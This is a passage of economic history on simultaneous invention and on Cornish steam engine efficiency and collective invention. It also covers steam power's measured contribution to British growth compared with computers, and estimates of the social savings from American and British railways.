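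The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which nobody has established. Periods when scientists were cut off from each other provide a partial check. During the First World War, the topics of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague on a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years, and found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Capable people can evidently miss whole lines of research for decades, although Clancy notes that the most important Soviet results may have been duplicated in the West or have reached it anyway.

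Critics attacked the 1922 list of multiples for being vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, has tried to solve this problem by relying on the judgment of later scientists. His algorithm looks for two papers that others repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, and it found 10,927 such pairs in a database of biomedical research. The paired papers tend to have similar texts, and journals often printed them back to back. Joint citation is a much better test of sameness than a shared name, and it confirms that close duplicates exist in large numbers. It can't give a reliable rate of simultaneous discovery, because the algorithm only detects papers with enough citations and enough accessible text around those citations.

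The ideas most at risk are probably those whose importance nobody could foresee. Lemley's own exceptions fit this. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin's effect on bacteria because mould had contaminated a sample, and Chester Carlson worked on the photocopier using electrostatic effects that other researchers had mostly ignored. Lemley found nobody else close to Carlson's invention.

### Did chance decide between England and France?

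Nicholas Crafts applied this reasoning to the whole Industrial Revolution in a well-known article of 1977. The working paper behind it, *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (Crafts 1975), treats invention as a search whose results are partly random. Crafts argues that one result is not enough to establish the odds, so England's being first to mechanise cotton spinning doesn't show that something about England was superior, as historians usually assume. When Walsall, a minor football club, beat the much stronger Arsenal 2–0 in an FA Cup tie, nobody concluded that Walsall would win most of their matches.

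France could plausibly have come first. According to figures that Crafts takes from Rostow, total production grew by 69% in France and 67% in Britain between 1700 and 1780. French inventors also came very close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice, in the 1740s and 1750s. An early success could have made later ones more likely, so Britain's clear lead by 1790 doesn't prove that it had a better chance in 1740.

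Crafts separates the question "why England?" from "why the eighteenth century?", and the second may have an answer even if the first does not. Suppose that, from 1700, there was a 5% chance each year that somebody in Europe would invent a good spinning machine. The chance of the century passing without one would be less than 1%, although nobody in 1700 could have predicted the decade or the country. The jenny is hard to call "due" even in this weaker sense, because Allen's wage data imply that it would have been profitable a century before it was invented.

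Crafts is right that England's lead can't prove that England was the more likely winner, but he goes too far in saying that it tells us nothing about the odds, because it is weak evidence that England was favored. If a historian initially thought England's chance of winning was equally likely to be 75% or 25%, then after seeing England win, they should consider 75% three times as likely as 25%.

Chance is a better explanation of who built the first jenny than of why so many new techniques took hold in Britain. Newcomen's engine was pumping British mines half a century before the jenny, so Britain's success in steam can't have resulted from early luck in cotton. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Why England*, simulated industrialisation many times with a model matched to the English economy of 1700. When they used French conditions instead, France had a less than 25% chance of industrialising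 faster than Britain. The figure depends on their model, which gives a large role to England's lower fertility and higher incomes. Still, it is a reasonable summary of where the argument stands, which is that Britain was more likely to lead but a French lead was quite possible.

### Large steps with several inventors

Simultaneous inventions are more likely when the steps are small, because many people can see the next one, and gradualists often cite them as evidence that inventions are small steps. But several people can also take a large step at once if something they all need has just become available or they are all trying to solve the same problem. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, which was a radical idea. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both abandoned the piston engine and propeller when they independently developed the jet engine.

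An invention can be a macroinvention even if a rival came up with it at the same time. Mokyr's definition requires that the idea have no clear precedent, and a precedent has to come earlier. Reis's device of 1860 therefore bears on whether Bell's telephone was new in this sense, but Gray's papers, filed the same day as Bell's, do not.

Simultaneous invention is even less informative about economic effects. If Watt had never lived, another engineer might have thought of the separate condenser within ten years or within forty. Either way, steam would still have had to replace water power mill by mill, so whether the invention was due doesn't explain why steam raised British productivity so slowly.

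## How much of a technology's gain comes after its introduction?

Steam's effect was slow partly because the early engines, including Watt's, burned a lot of coal. In Crafts's series, coal use per horsepower falls from 30 pounds with Newcomen's engines to 2 in the early twentieth century. The working paper gives these amounts per year, but they must be per hour, because even a perfect engine could not produce one horsepower for a full week on 30 pounds of coal. The hourly unit also fits an 1841 price list reproduced in *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari 2004), in which the engine builder Benjamin Hick listed 14 pounds per horsepower-hour for his low-pressure engines and 5 for his high-pressure ones.

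Watt's share of the gain depends on how it is measured. Coal consumption fell by 28 pounds, and 17.5 pounds of that, or 63%, came with Watt's engine. But later engines achieved a far larger proportional reduction. The absolute measure suits an owner with a fixed amount of pumping to do, while the proportional one suits an economy that uses far more steam as steam gets cheaper, because it measures how much more work each ton of coal can do.

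Crafts's four figures, spread over two centuries, can't show whether the later gains came smoothly or in jumps. Much better evidence comes from the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, where engineers published the performance of their engines every month.

### Duty

Cornish mine owners had more reason than most to care about fuel. Their mines needed pumps to keep out water, but Cornwall had no coal. Ships brought it from Wales, and for a time the government taxed it. According to Cornish Mining WHS's *Engineers and inventors*, only five Newcomen engines were working in Cornwall in 1727 and about 20 in 1740.

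They judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on one bushel of coal:

duty = (weight of water lifted per stroke × length of stroke × number of strokes) / bushels of coal burned

One horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds of work, so duty can be converted into coal per horsepower-hour. The conversion requires a weight for the bushel, which is a measure of volume. Engineers usually took it to weigh 84 pounds, but the Welsh coal used in Cornwall was heavier, and from 1835 the Cornish reports used 94. The table uses 84 pounds for Smeaton and Watt and 94 for the later Cornish engines. The duties come from Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001), which takes the Cornish figures from the engineer William Pole's 1844 treatise.

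| Engine | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 17.6 |
| Watt's first engines | 18 | 9.2 |
| Watt's mature design | 26 | 6.4 |
| Cornish average, 1821 | 28 | 6.6 |
| Cornish best, 1821 | 47 | 4.0 |
| Cornish average, early 1840s | 50 | 3.7 |
| Cornish best, early 1840s | 100 | 1.9 |

Watt's first engines needed about half as much coal as Smeaton's best to do the same work, and the best Cornish engines of the 1840s needed about a fifth as much as Watt's first. The figure of 26 million foot-pounds of work per bushel of coal may overstate the efficiency of Watt's engines of the 1780s. Grace's Guide, a reference site on industrial history, quotes Lean, a Cornish engine reporter, as finding no record that those engines reached it in practice. One of the best Cornish engines from Watt's firm reached a little over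 30 million in 1814–15.

By the 1840s, the best Cornish engines already burned less than 2 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, a level that Crafts's series reaches only in the early twentieth century. Most steam users could not simply copy them, because they were pumping engines whose slow, uneven stroke was unsuitable for driving mill machinery.

### Lean's Engine Reporter

After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Cornish mines neglected their engines for about a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing each engine's duty every month, along with its dimensions, load and engineer's name. They hired Joel Lean, a respected colleague, to collect the figures. The publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, continued until 1904, mostly under his descendants.

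The measurements were fairly good. A locked counter on each engine recorded the strokes, and only the reporter had the key. The weakest figure was the weight of water, which the Leans calculated from the size of the pumps, as if every stroke filled them. When engineers weighed the water from three engines, they found 4%, 7.6% and 13.5% less than the Leans had calculated. Errors of this size matter when comparing two engines, but they can't account for a doubling of the average.

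A bigger problem is that the *Reporter* included only about half of Cornwall's known pumping engines in 1834, 40% in 1838 and 13% in 1864, and large engines were much more likely to appear than small ones. The published average therefore describes the engines whose owners cared most about fuel.

### How the engines saved coal

In a simple low-pressure engine, steam enters the cylinder throughout the stroke and still has some push left when it goes to the condenser. In expansive working, a valve shuts off the steam early in the stroke, and the steam already inside drives the piston the rest of the way as it expands. If its pressure falls in proportion as its volume grows, steam cut off after a fraction 1/r of the stroke does

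1 + ln r

times as much work per pound as steam admitted for the whole stroke. With the cut-off at a quarter of the stroke, r is 4 and each pound of steam does about 2.4 times as much work. Real engines gained less, because they lost heat and had some pressure pushing back on the piston.

Watt patented expansive working in 1782, but low-pressure steam has little expansive force. The method needed high-pressure steam, which required stronger boilers. In the 1810s two Cornish engineers, Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf, introduced such boilers and engines to use them. Others then spent years strengthening pump rods and other parts that broke under the sudden force of the steam.

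The next large saving came from insulation. In 1825 Samuel Grose built an engine at a mine called Wheal Hope and carefully wrapped its pipes, cylinder and boilers to keep in the heat. Its duty passed 60 million, while two other new engines that year reached about 42 million. Grose's next engine passed 80 million. Insulation was not a radical idea, but performance apparently rose by almost half, although the engines worked in different mines, so insulation may not explain the whole difference.

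The historian Donald Cardwell tried to work out how much of the improvement came from high pressure itself. In a trial in 1835, an engine at the Fowey Consols mine achieved a duty of 125 million, over four times that of the best Watt engine. Its steam was at about 148°C, compared with 100°C for Watt's. The maximum efficiency of a heat engine is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the temperature of the steam and T₂ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. This limit is 31.5% for the Cornish engine and 22.8% for Watt's, so the hotter steam accounts for a gain of only about 40%. Cardwell attributed most of the rest to small improvements, and Nuvolari agrees.

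That conclusion understates the contribution of high pressure. The formula gives the limit for a perfect engine, and Watt's engines were far below their limit. Expansive working brings an engine closer to its limit, but it saves much coal only when the steam starts at high pressure. Some of the gain that Cardwell attributes to small improvements therefore also depended on high pressure.

### Why rivals shared their designs

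Robert Allen called this kind of progress "collective invention". Competing firms or engineers openly share their designs and results. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland in northern England between 1850 and 1875. When a firm there built a taller or hotter blast furnace, it told its competitors how well the furnace worked, and the next firm to build made its furnace slightly taller or hotter still. Furnaces grew from 50 to 80 feet, and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from 600°F to 1,400°F, which saved a great deal of fuel.

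Nuvolari explains in *Collective Inventions* why Cornwall worked the same way. Mines typically divided their ownership into 64 shares, and investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the district. Engineers worked for a fee and moved from job to job, so a high published duty was good advertising. Mine owners and engineers also remembered that Watt and Boulton had charged mines a third of the value of the coal their engines saved, and had used Watt's patent to block Cornish engineers who were trying to improve the design.

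Several engineers then chose not to patent valuable inventions. Trevithick did not patent his high-pressure pumping engine of 1812, which became the standard Cornish design, and Grose did not patent the insulation, though he was advised to. When James Sims did patent an engine in 1841, other engineers and mine owners avoided it, even though the first one built had one of the highest duties in the county.

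Nuvolari also points to patent counts. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% in the period up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852. Nuvolari's table in *Data for engineering design* shows that this was mainly because the national total rose from 128 to 1,007, while the number of Cornish patents fell from 12 to 9. Cornish engineers did not join the national boom in patenting, but they had never taken out many patents. The individual cases are better evidence of a local dislike of patents.

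The effect of the sharing is also hard to establish because the *Reporter* began at almost the same time as the high-pressure engines. Coal cost even more in London than in Cornwall, yet London's waterworks did not install a Cornish engine until 1838, so expensive coal was not enough to produce the improvement. This makes it more likely that sharing helped, although London differed from Cornwall in other ways.

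Mokyr considers collective invention rare and short-lived. Nuvolari replies with more possible examples, including Mississippi steamboats and the silk industry of Lyon, but nobody has counted such cases systematically. The Cornish arrangement was fragile. In 1847 William West, a leading engineer who thought the *Reporter* understated the duty of his engines, moved their reports to a rival publication.

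### Steps or a slope?

Pole wrote that the improvements since 1821 had come so gradually that it was hard to say when they were made or who made them. The engine records only partly support this. Nuvolari measured how far engines differed from the average in each year and found that the best moved further ahead of the rest in 1811–18, 1826–34 and 1838–42, with the gap narrowing after each period.

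Trevithick and Woolf produced the first burst of gains. Woolf's engine used two cylinders, and the steam expanded first in a small one and then in a larger one. Engines in the first reports had clustered around 20 million. Woolf's first engine in Cornwall, at the Wheal Abraham mine, passed 40 million and then 50 million. But the cylinders leaked, the cast-iron boilers cracked and clogged, and most of his early engines lost much of their advantage. In 1825 one mine tested a new two-cylinder engine against a new single-cylinder one. Both reached about 42 million, and Cornwall settled on the single cylinder because it was cheaper to build and maintain.

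The second burst followed Grose's insulation and greater use of expansion. In the third, rival engineers pushed the established design to its limits, and one engine passed 100 million in the monthly reports.

The average rose more smoothly than the best because it combined dozens of engines of different ages. Nuvolari divided the average's growth between new engines and improvements to old ones, and found that new engines contributed more than twice as much in each seven-year period from 1814 to 1835. Some engines counted as new may have been old ones moved from another mine, but new engines would still have contributed more even if a fair number were misclassified. The average could therefore rise only as fast as mines bought engines, and it rose most while Cornish copper mining was expanding.

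About 60 engineers or partnerships appear in the reports, but only a handful ever competed for the highest duty. Most of the others waited for evidence that a new feature worked before adopting it. Nuvolari and Verspagen's *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (2009) calls the high-pressure expansive engine a "watershed". The Cornish records are consistent with both that description and gradualism, because a few sudden improvements in individual engines became a steady rise in duty across the county.

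After the early 1840s, both the average and the best duty fell. The mines were using poorer coal, and more of their pump shafts ran at an angle, which increased friction. Some of the fall was deliberate. Extreme expansion of the steam jolted the machinery, and a local newspaper argued that above a duty of 70 million, breakages cost more than the coal saved.

### Learning by using

Some of the gains came from operating the engines, which Rosenberg called "learning by using". In a passage quoted in *Data for engineering design*, he argues that nobody can fully predict how a complex machine will perform under prolonged stress, so some of its characteristics become clear only after long use.

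Cornish engines ran day and night, which gave their operators plenty of experience. John Farey, an engineer who studied them, listed what a crew had to learn about each new engine, such as how to manage the fires, how many boilers to use, and when to cut off the steam. Farey expected an engine's duty (the work it did per bushel of coal) to rise as the crew learned and then fall as the engine wore out. Few of the engines that Nuvolari followed fit this pattern neatly, because repairs and alterations kept changing their performance.

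Operating results also improved later designs. They let engineers find the best cylinder size, which no theory of the time could have predicted. In 1839 the Leans compared engines of different sizes and found that duty rose with cylinder diameter up to about 80 inches and then fell. Twenty years later, Sims recommended 85 inches and advised anyone who needed more power to build two engines.

Rosenberg's main modern example was aircraft. Airlines learned from experience how long a jet engine could safely run between overhauls, which cut maintenance costs without any change to the engine. Manufacturers learned how much spare strength and power a design had, and could then build a longer version that carried more passengers. In Cornwall, learning that led to changes in the machine seems to have mattered more than learning how to use it, since new engines contributed most of the growth in duty.

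### Oil and rayon

The economist John Enos (1958), in *A Measure of the Rate of Technological Progress in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied major new twentieth-century refining processes, including cracking, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. He found that introducing the processes reduced costs by an average of 1.5% a year, while improving them afterwards reduced costs by an average of 4.5% a year. The comparison is sensitive to the dates chosen, because the gain from introducing a process happens once, and its annual rate depends on how many years one spreads it over.

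Samuel Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, studied costs at Du Pont's rayon plants. He called a technical change minor if skilled engineers would have expected it to be fairly easy to develop, and major if they would have expected it to be difficult. Together, the minor changes reduced costs by more than the major ones. This is good evidence that easy changes add up, but weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because Hollander studied factories that were already making rayon and so left the invention of rayon out of the comparison.

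### Can the credit be divided?

All these comparisons face the objection that an improvement depends on the thing it improves. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of a job from £100 to £50, and later improvements cut it to £10. Counting each saving when it occurred, the invention saved £50 and the improvements saved £40. But if the improvements were impossible without the invention, the cost would have stayed at £100 without it, so one could credit the invention with the whole £90. One could still credit the improvements with £40, because without them the cost would have stayed at £50. The two credits add up to £130, although the total saving was only £90.

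Both claims are correct, but they answer different questions. If £40 of the £90 in savings arrived decades after the invention, that delay is the same however one divides the credit. For judging how quickly a technology changed the economy, the useful division is by when the savings arrived.

The claim to the whole £90 also assumes that nobody else would have made the invention and that the older technology would have stood still. Smeaton nearly doubled the duty of Newcomen's engine by testing a small model and changing one part at a time, without any new principle. Not every improvement depends on the latest breakthrough, since insulation would have saved coal on Newcomen's engine too.

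Deciding what counts as the breakthrough is a harder problem. If it is Watt's condenser, the high-pressure engine is a later improvement, and most of the proportional gain in Cornwall came after the introduction. If Trevithick and Woolf made a second breakthrough, a good part of that gain counts as the result of a breakthrough rather than of later improvement. Enos and Hollander had to make similar choices, and a historian who chooses differently will get different shares.

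Improvements to one design eventually run out. By the early 1840s Cornish engineers had improved the single-cylinder engine about as much as was possible, and they had little success finding a better design.

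## How much did steam power add to British growth, and when?

By the early 1840s the best Cornish engines did about five times as much work per pound of coal as Watt's first engines. But Cornwall had only 5–10% of Britain's steam power, and most British businesses outside a few industries used no steam. The effect on national output depended on how many engines Britain had and what they cost to run.

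| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (1910) |

The horsepower figures come from the historian John Kanefsky. Crafts's 2003 working paper gave 160,000 horsepower each for steam and water in 1830, but the published 2004 article gives 165,000 each. The later figure is probably right, because only it matches the stated total of 350,000 once windmills are included.

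The costs are for a textile mill near Manchester and cover fuel, labour, interest and wear, except that the 1760 figure is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, since no mill used one yet. Between 1800 and 1830 the cost in pounds did not change, although prices in general were falling. High-pressure engines were already saving coal in Cornwall, but Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so the extra equipment wasn't worth buying. In the early 1840s the Lancashire boiler made high pressure economical in textile mills.

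Steamships had a similar delay. Early ones burned so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 a steam voyage of more than about 3,500 miles was still unprofitable, and only by the 1890s could steamships profitably sail from Britain to the Far East.

Steam power also stayed concentrated in a few industries. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of it, while farming and most services used hardly any.

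### From cheaper power to national growth

Crafts calculated steam's contribution to growth in output per worker by adding the gain from cheaper power to the gain from having more engines per worker.

For the first part, Crafts used the social saving. At the prices of 1900, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the difference by the horsepower in use at the end of the period gives

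(£7.90 − £4.00) × 9.659 million = £37.67 million = 1.84% of GDP

Spread over forty years, this is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

The second part comes from steam horsepower per worker, which grew by 3.9% a year. Nobody recorded what steam engines earned for their owners, so Crafts estimated those earnings at 2.2% of national income, based on the engines' share of the capital stock. Multiplying 3.9% by 2.2% gives 0.09 points a year. Adding the first part brings the total contribution of stationary engines to 0.14 points a year between 1870 and 1910.

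The first part is probably too high, like any social saving after a large fall in price. The price of power roughly halved, so if users would have spent the same total at either price, the true gain is about 0.03 points a year instead of 0.05.

Crafts had no fall in Lancashire's costs to include in the estimate for 1800–1830. The published article counts only the coal that Cornish engineers were saving by the early 1830s. This saving was worth £84,300 a year and adds 0.001 percentage points to annual growth.

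### The total for steam

The next table gives steam's contribution in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker. The totals include railways, which account for more than half of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870.

| Period | Stationary engines | All steam, 2003 working paper | All steam, 2004 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
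| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The published totals differ from the working paper's because Crafts added steamships, which contributed 0.03 points a year from 1850 to 1870 and 0.10 afterwards. This makes the published totals the better ones to use. In them, steam's contribution still peaks in 1850–1870, 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent, but it falls much less afterwards than in the working paper.

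Steam accounted for little of Britain's growth in output per worker from 1800 to 1830, but for a substantial share from 1830 to 1860. According to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, output per worker grew by 0.31% a year in the first period and 0.92% a year in the second. Steam contributed 0.02 percentage points a year in the first period, about 6% of the growth, and an average of about 0.27 points in the second, nearly 30%.

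Compounded, these contributions had raised output per worker by about 1% by 1830, 5% by 1850, and 29% by 1910. On these figures, most of steam's effect on the British economy came after 1850.

Nick von Tunzelmann had already found a small early effect in 1978. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) reports his estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower if Watt had never invented his improved engine, a loss of roughly a month's growth at the time. Crafts's own estimate of the social saving for 1760–1800 is 0.2% of GDP. Both calculations compare Watt-era engines with older steam engines, so they measure the value of the improvement, not of steam power as a whole.

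### Steam compared with computers

Crafts chose this method because the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had used it for information technology (computers, software and telecommunications equipment) in the United States. They estimated that information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1974–1990, 0.87 in 1991–1995 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. Steam never added more than 0.41 points a year, which is less than information technology added even in 1974–1990, when economists were still wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

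Compounded, the American figures come to a gain of about 30% in 28 years, almost exactly what steam contributed to British output per worker in 150 years. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle about computers may be why people expected so much of them so soon.

The comparison with computers somewhat understates steam's relative contribution. American statisticians count a faster computer as a larger quantity of computing equipment, but nobody has made a similar adjustment for better steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the American contribution, which would be about 0.5 without it for 1974–1990. The American figures also leave out farming, which used few computers, while the British ones cover the whole economy. Correcting for these differences would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

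Steam's contribution to British growth lasted longer than information technology's. Crafts and Mills (2019), in *The Pre-1914 UK Productivity Slowdown*, estimate that information technology added 1.04 percentage points a year in 1996–2007 but only 0.23 in 2008–2018. More than a century after Watt, steam was still adding 0.31 points a year.

### Did Britain slow down when steam ran out?

If a general purpose technology drives growth, growth should slow when the technology is exhausted and nothing has replaced it. In 1952 Henry Phelps Brown and S. J. Handfield-Jones argued that this was why productivity faltered in late-Victorian Britain, in the gap between steam and electricity. In 2018 a deputy governor of the Bank of England compared Britain's recent productivity problems with that period.

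Crafts and Mills found that the slowdown was real but came earlier than most historians had thought. Growth in output per hour fell from 2.06% a year in 1856–1873 to 1.18% in 1873–1899, a drop of 0.88 percentage points. Steam's contribution fell by only 0.10 points over roughly the same years, so its decline explains at most about a ninth of the slowdown. In industry, where the effect would be most likely to appear, steam's contribution rose from 0.41 points a year in 1850–1870 to 0.51 in 1870–1910. Most of the slowdown came from farming and mining.

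The data do not allow separate estimates for the years within 1870–1910, so steam's contribution could have been high until 1895 and then fallen without the average showing it. But growth in output per hour slowed only mildly after 1899, from 1.18% to 0.84%, so even then there would be little slowdown for steam to explain.

### What the accounts leave out

Crafts's figures for steam's contribution to growth include cheaper power and the return on engines, railways and ships. They exclude spillovers, such as the gains to a factory that could move closer to its customers because it no longer needed a river.

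Crafts thinks these gains were negligible before 1850. Von Tunzelmann had pointed out that inventors developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power. Birmingham and Manchester had also grown into industrial centres with the help of canals, so railways did little to change where industry was.

Steam's contribution to growth in the later period is more doubtful. The Corliss engine, an American design with better valves, gave smoother power and used less fuel. In *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001) compared where Americans installed Corliss engines and waterwheels, and concluded that the engine helped move industry from the countryside to large cities. Firms there could share suppliers and workers, which made them more productive.

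Britain got its first Corliss engine in 1861. The American result probably applies less strongly to Britain, because steam power had caught up with water power there by 1830, about thirty years earlier than in the United States, and Britain already had big industrial cities.

Crafts replies that counting spillovers would strengthen the finding that steam's effect came late, since they came mostly after 1850, when steam's measured contribution was already largest. This reply is good on timing but less convincing on size. In the 2002 draft, Crafts credited American electrification with spillovers of 0.24 points a year between 1899 and 1929. If British steam had spillovers that large in 1850–1870, its total contribution would be 0.65 points, close to the 0.68 for information technology. Nobody has measured steam's spillovers, or convincingly measured those from computers, so the comparison between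 the two technologies is less secure than the finding about timing.

Another objection is that growth accounting does not show what would have happened without steam. Crafts agrees, and calls this a much harder question. Fogel's approach, which leaves out the return on capital, lowers the estimate of steam's contribution to 0.04 percentage points a year in 1830–1850, 0.21 in 1850–1870 and 0.16 in 1870–1910. The contribution still peaks in 1850–1870, but at half the growth-accounting estimate.

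The accounts may also understate how much Britain came to depend on steam, because comparing new steam engines with old ones doesn't show how the economy would have managed without any. British water power never exceeded about 230,000 horsepower in Kanefsky's figures, and by 1907 steam supplied over forty times as much. A mill owner without steam in 1800 could usually have found a stream, but a century later there were not nearly enough streams, and an economy without steam would have had to be organised very differently.

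### Steam and the Industrial Revolution

Most economic historians now believe that British growth as a whole was slower than once thought, which fits with steam's small early contribution. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth estimates sharply downwards in the 1980s and early 1990s, and the current estimate for 1800–1830 is 0.31%.

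In their account, productivity grew rapidly in only a few industries. Using Harley's figures, Crafts attributes 0.34 of the 0.56 percentage points of annual TFP growth between 1780 and 1860 to cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways. But even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers, so national productivity rose slowly.

The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages hide the transformation of regions such as Lancashire, and that the statistics miss much of the work of women and children and much of the innovation in small workshops. They are right about the regions, but regional transformation is compatible with slow national growth. The missing work is a more serious problem, because if its output grew faster than the rest, the national growth estimate is too low.

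One way to check an estimate of TFP growth is to calculate it from incomes. When an economy gets more output from the same inputs, somebody receives the extra income, so TFP growth should equal the average growth of real wages, profit rates and rents, weighted by their shares of national income. Crafts calculated TFP growth both from incomes and from quantities of output and inputs.

| Period | TFP growth from output and inputs (% a year) | TFP growth from wages, profits and rents (% a year) |
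|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 1830–1860 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The check is only partly independent, since Crafts had to infer profits from national income. Still, both columns show a gradual acceleration, and neither is close to the old estimates. In 1800–1830 the two methods differ by 0.16 points, eight times steam's whole contribution in those years, so national statistics are too imprecise to confirm or refute the steam estimate, which depends on the counts of engines and their costs.

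Peter Temin raised a different objection in 1997. If only a few British industries had improved, Britain should have imported most other manufactured goods, but it exported many of them. Temin concluded that innovation was widespread. Harley and Crafts answered in 2000 with a model of British trade in which a growing population on limited land had to import food, and paid for it partly by exporting manufactures whose production had hardly improved. The trade figures therefore fit either view. Even if Temin is right, steam explains little of this wider innovation, because most of these industries used little steam power.

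Even slow growth was an achievement, because Britain's population was rising quickly. It grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times as fast as in the previous seventy years. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, population growth on this scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but this time they rose by 12%.

Bouscasse and colleagues, who estimate productivity from wages, find a larger role for steam. When land is fixed and important, each additional worker adds less to output, so wages should fall as population rises. Wages did not fall, which could mean either that productivity grew very fast or that land had become less important. If they hold land's importance constant, they get productivity growth of 16% per decade between 1800 and 1870. If they let it change, they get 5%, and they estimate that the gain in output from 1% more land fell from 0.54%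 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29% by 1860. They attribute this fall to steam, because an economy that gets its energy from coal needs less land to feed horses and grow wood.

Steam may therefore have contributed a good deal that growth accountants would not attribute to it. The timing is a problem for this argument, however, because productivity growth in the model's series speeds up around 1810, when Britain still had more water power than steam. The model also contains no measure of steam power, and infers land's declining importance from rents and the capital stock after 1760. Coal also saved land without steam engines, chiefly by replacing firewood in homes and furnaces, although steam pumps helped miners reach some of that coal.

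## Could the economy have done without railways?

Historians once gave railways enormous credit for American economic growth. Rostow called their influence "decisive", and the traffic figures seemed to support him. In 1851–52 American boats carried about six times as much freight as the railways, but by 1889 the railways carried about five times as much as the boats.

But railways could have won all this traffic with even a small price advantage. Fogel (1962) measured that advantage in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* by estimating the social saving on freight in 1890.

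### America in 1890

Fogel started with food. By 1890 the north-eastern states produced only 36% of the wheat and 27% of the pork they needed, while the Midwest had a huge surplus. Wheat, corn, beef and pork went from farms to a few large Midwestern markets, such as Chicago and St. Louis, and from there to about ninety cities in the East and South. Fogel calculated the saving separately for each stage.

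On the long routes between cities, the main substitute for rail was water transport, which was cheaper. At the quoted rates, the 1890 shipments would have cost about $38 million less by water. In his 1964 book, Fogel added the costs that these rates left out. Boats were slow, and ice closed the northern canals for about five months a year, so merchants would have needed larger stocks. He put the cost of this at $48 million. Lost cargo, transfers between boats, extra wagon trips and canal costs paid by taxpayers added another $63 million. On balance, railways saved $73 million on the long routes, or 0.6% of gross national product (GNP).

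Without railways, goods on the short routes from farm to market would have moved mostly by wagon. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) put the cost of carrying a ton one mile at 23.1 cents by wagon, 0.63 cents by rail and 0.49 cents by water in *Growth Off the Rails*. Excluding loading costs, carrying a ton ten miles by wagon cost as much as carrying it about 370 miles by rail.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, explain that Fogel assumed farmers without railways would have abandoned land more than 40 miles from navigable water, and he counted its rent, $154 million a year, as lost. For land closer to water, he counted up to $94 million in extra transport costs. The loss on short routes therefore came to 2.1% of GNP, and the loss on all farm products to 2.7%.

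Fogel also designed a replacement network of 37 canals totalling 5,000 miles, and checked the gradients along each route. He estimated that these canals would have made up for 30% of the loss on the short routes. When he extended his results to all freight, without the new canals, the total loss came to at most 4.7% of GNP. This figure depends on America's waterways. Leunig reports that if wagons had been the only alternative, railways would have been worth over a third of national income by Fogel's method.

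Albert Fishlow, working independently, estimated that railways saved about 4% of GNP in 1859. Only 8% of this saving came from the main trunk lines, because they mostly followed routes that already had good canals. The lines that replaced wagons were the most valuable. Fishlow's figure for 1890 was about twice Fogel's, a difference of some $600 million, even though both used the same method.

### What was a passenger's time worth?

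Gary Hawke applied the method to England and Wales for the year 1865. He estimated that railways saved 4.1% of GDP on freight, close to Fogel's estimate. For passengers, he estimated a saving of either 1.6% or 5.8%, depending on whether first-class rail travel was assumed to be as comfortable as the inside of a stagecoach or as a privately hired carriage.

Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, found a mistake in the higher figure. Hawke had charged each private-carriage passenger two shillings a mile, but that was the price of the whole carriage, which could hold three or four people. Hawke had also assumed that third-class passengers would otherwise have gone by coach, and he gave no value to the time they saved. Leunig argues that most of them would have walked, as railway managers told Parliament at the time.

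In 1865, a ten-mile journey took four hours on foot and about 27 minutes by train. The third-class fare was about 10 pence, and the average third-class passenger earned 6.5 pence an hour, so the time saved was worth about 23 pence at that wage. The train therefore left the passenger 13 pence better off than walking, or 10 pence worse off if their time is given no value. American travellers also often took the train when a boat was cheaper.

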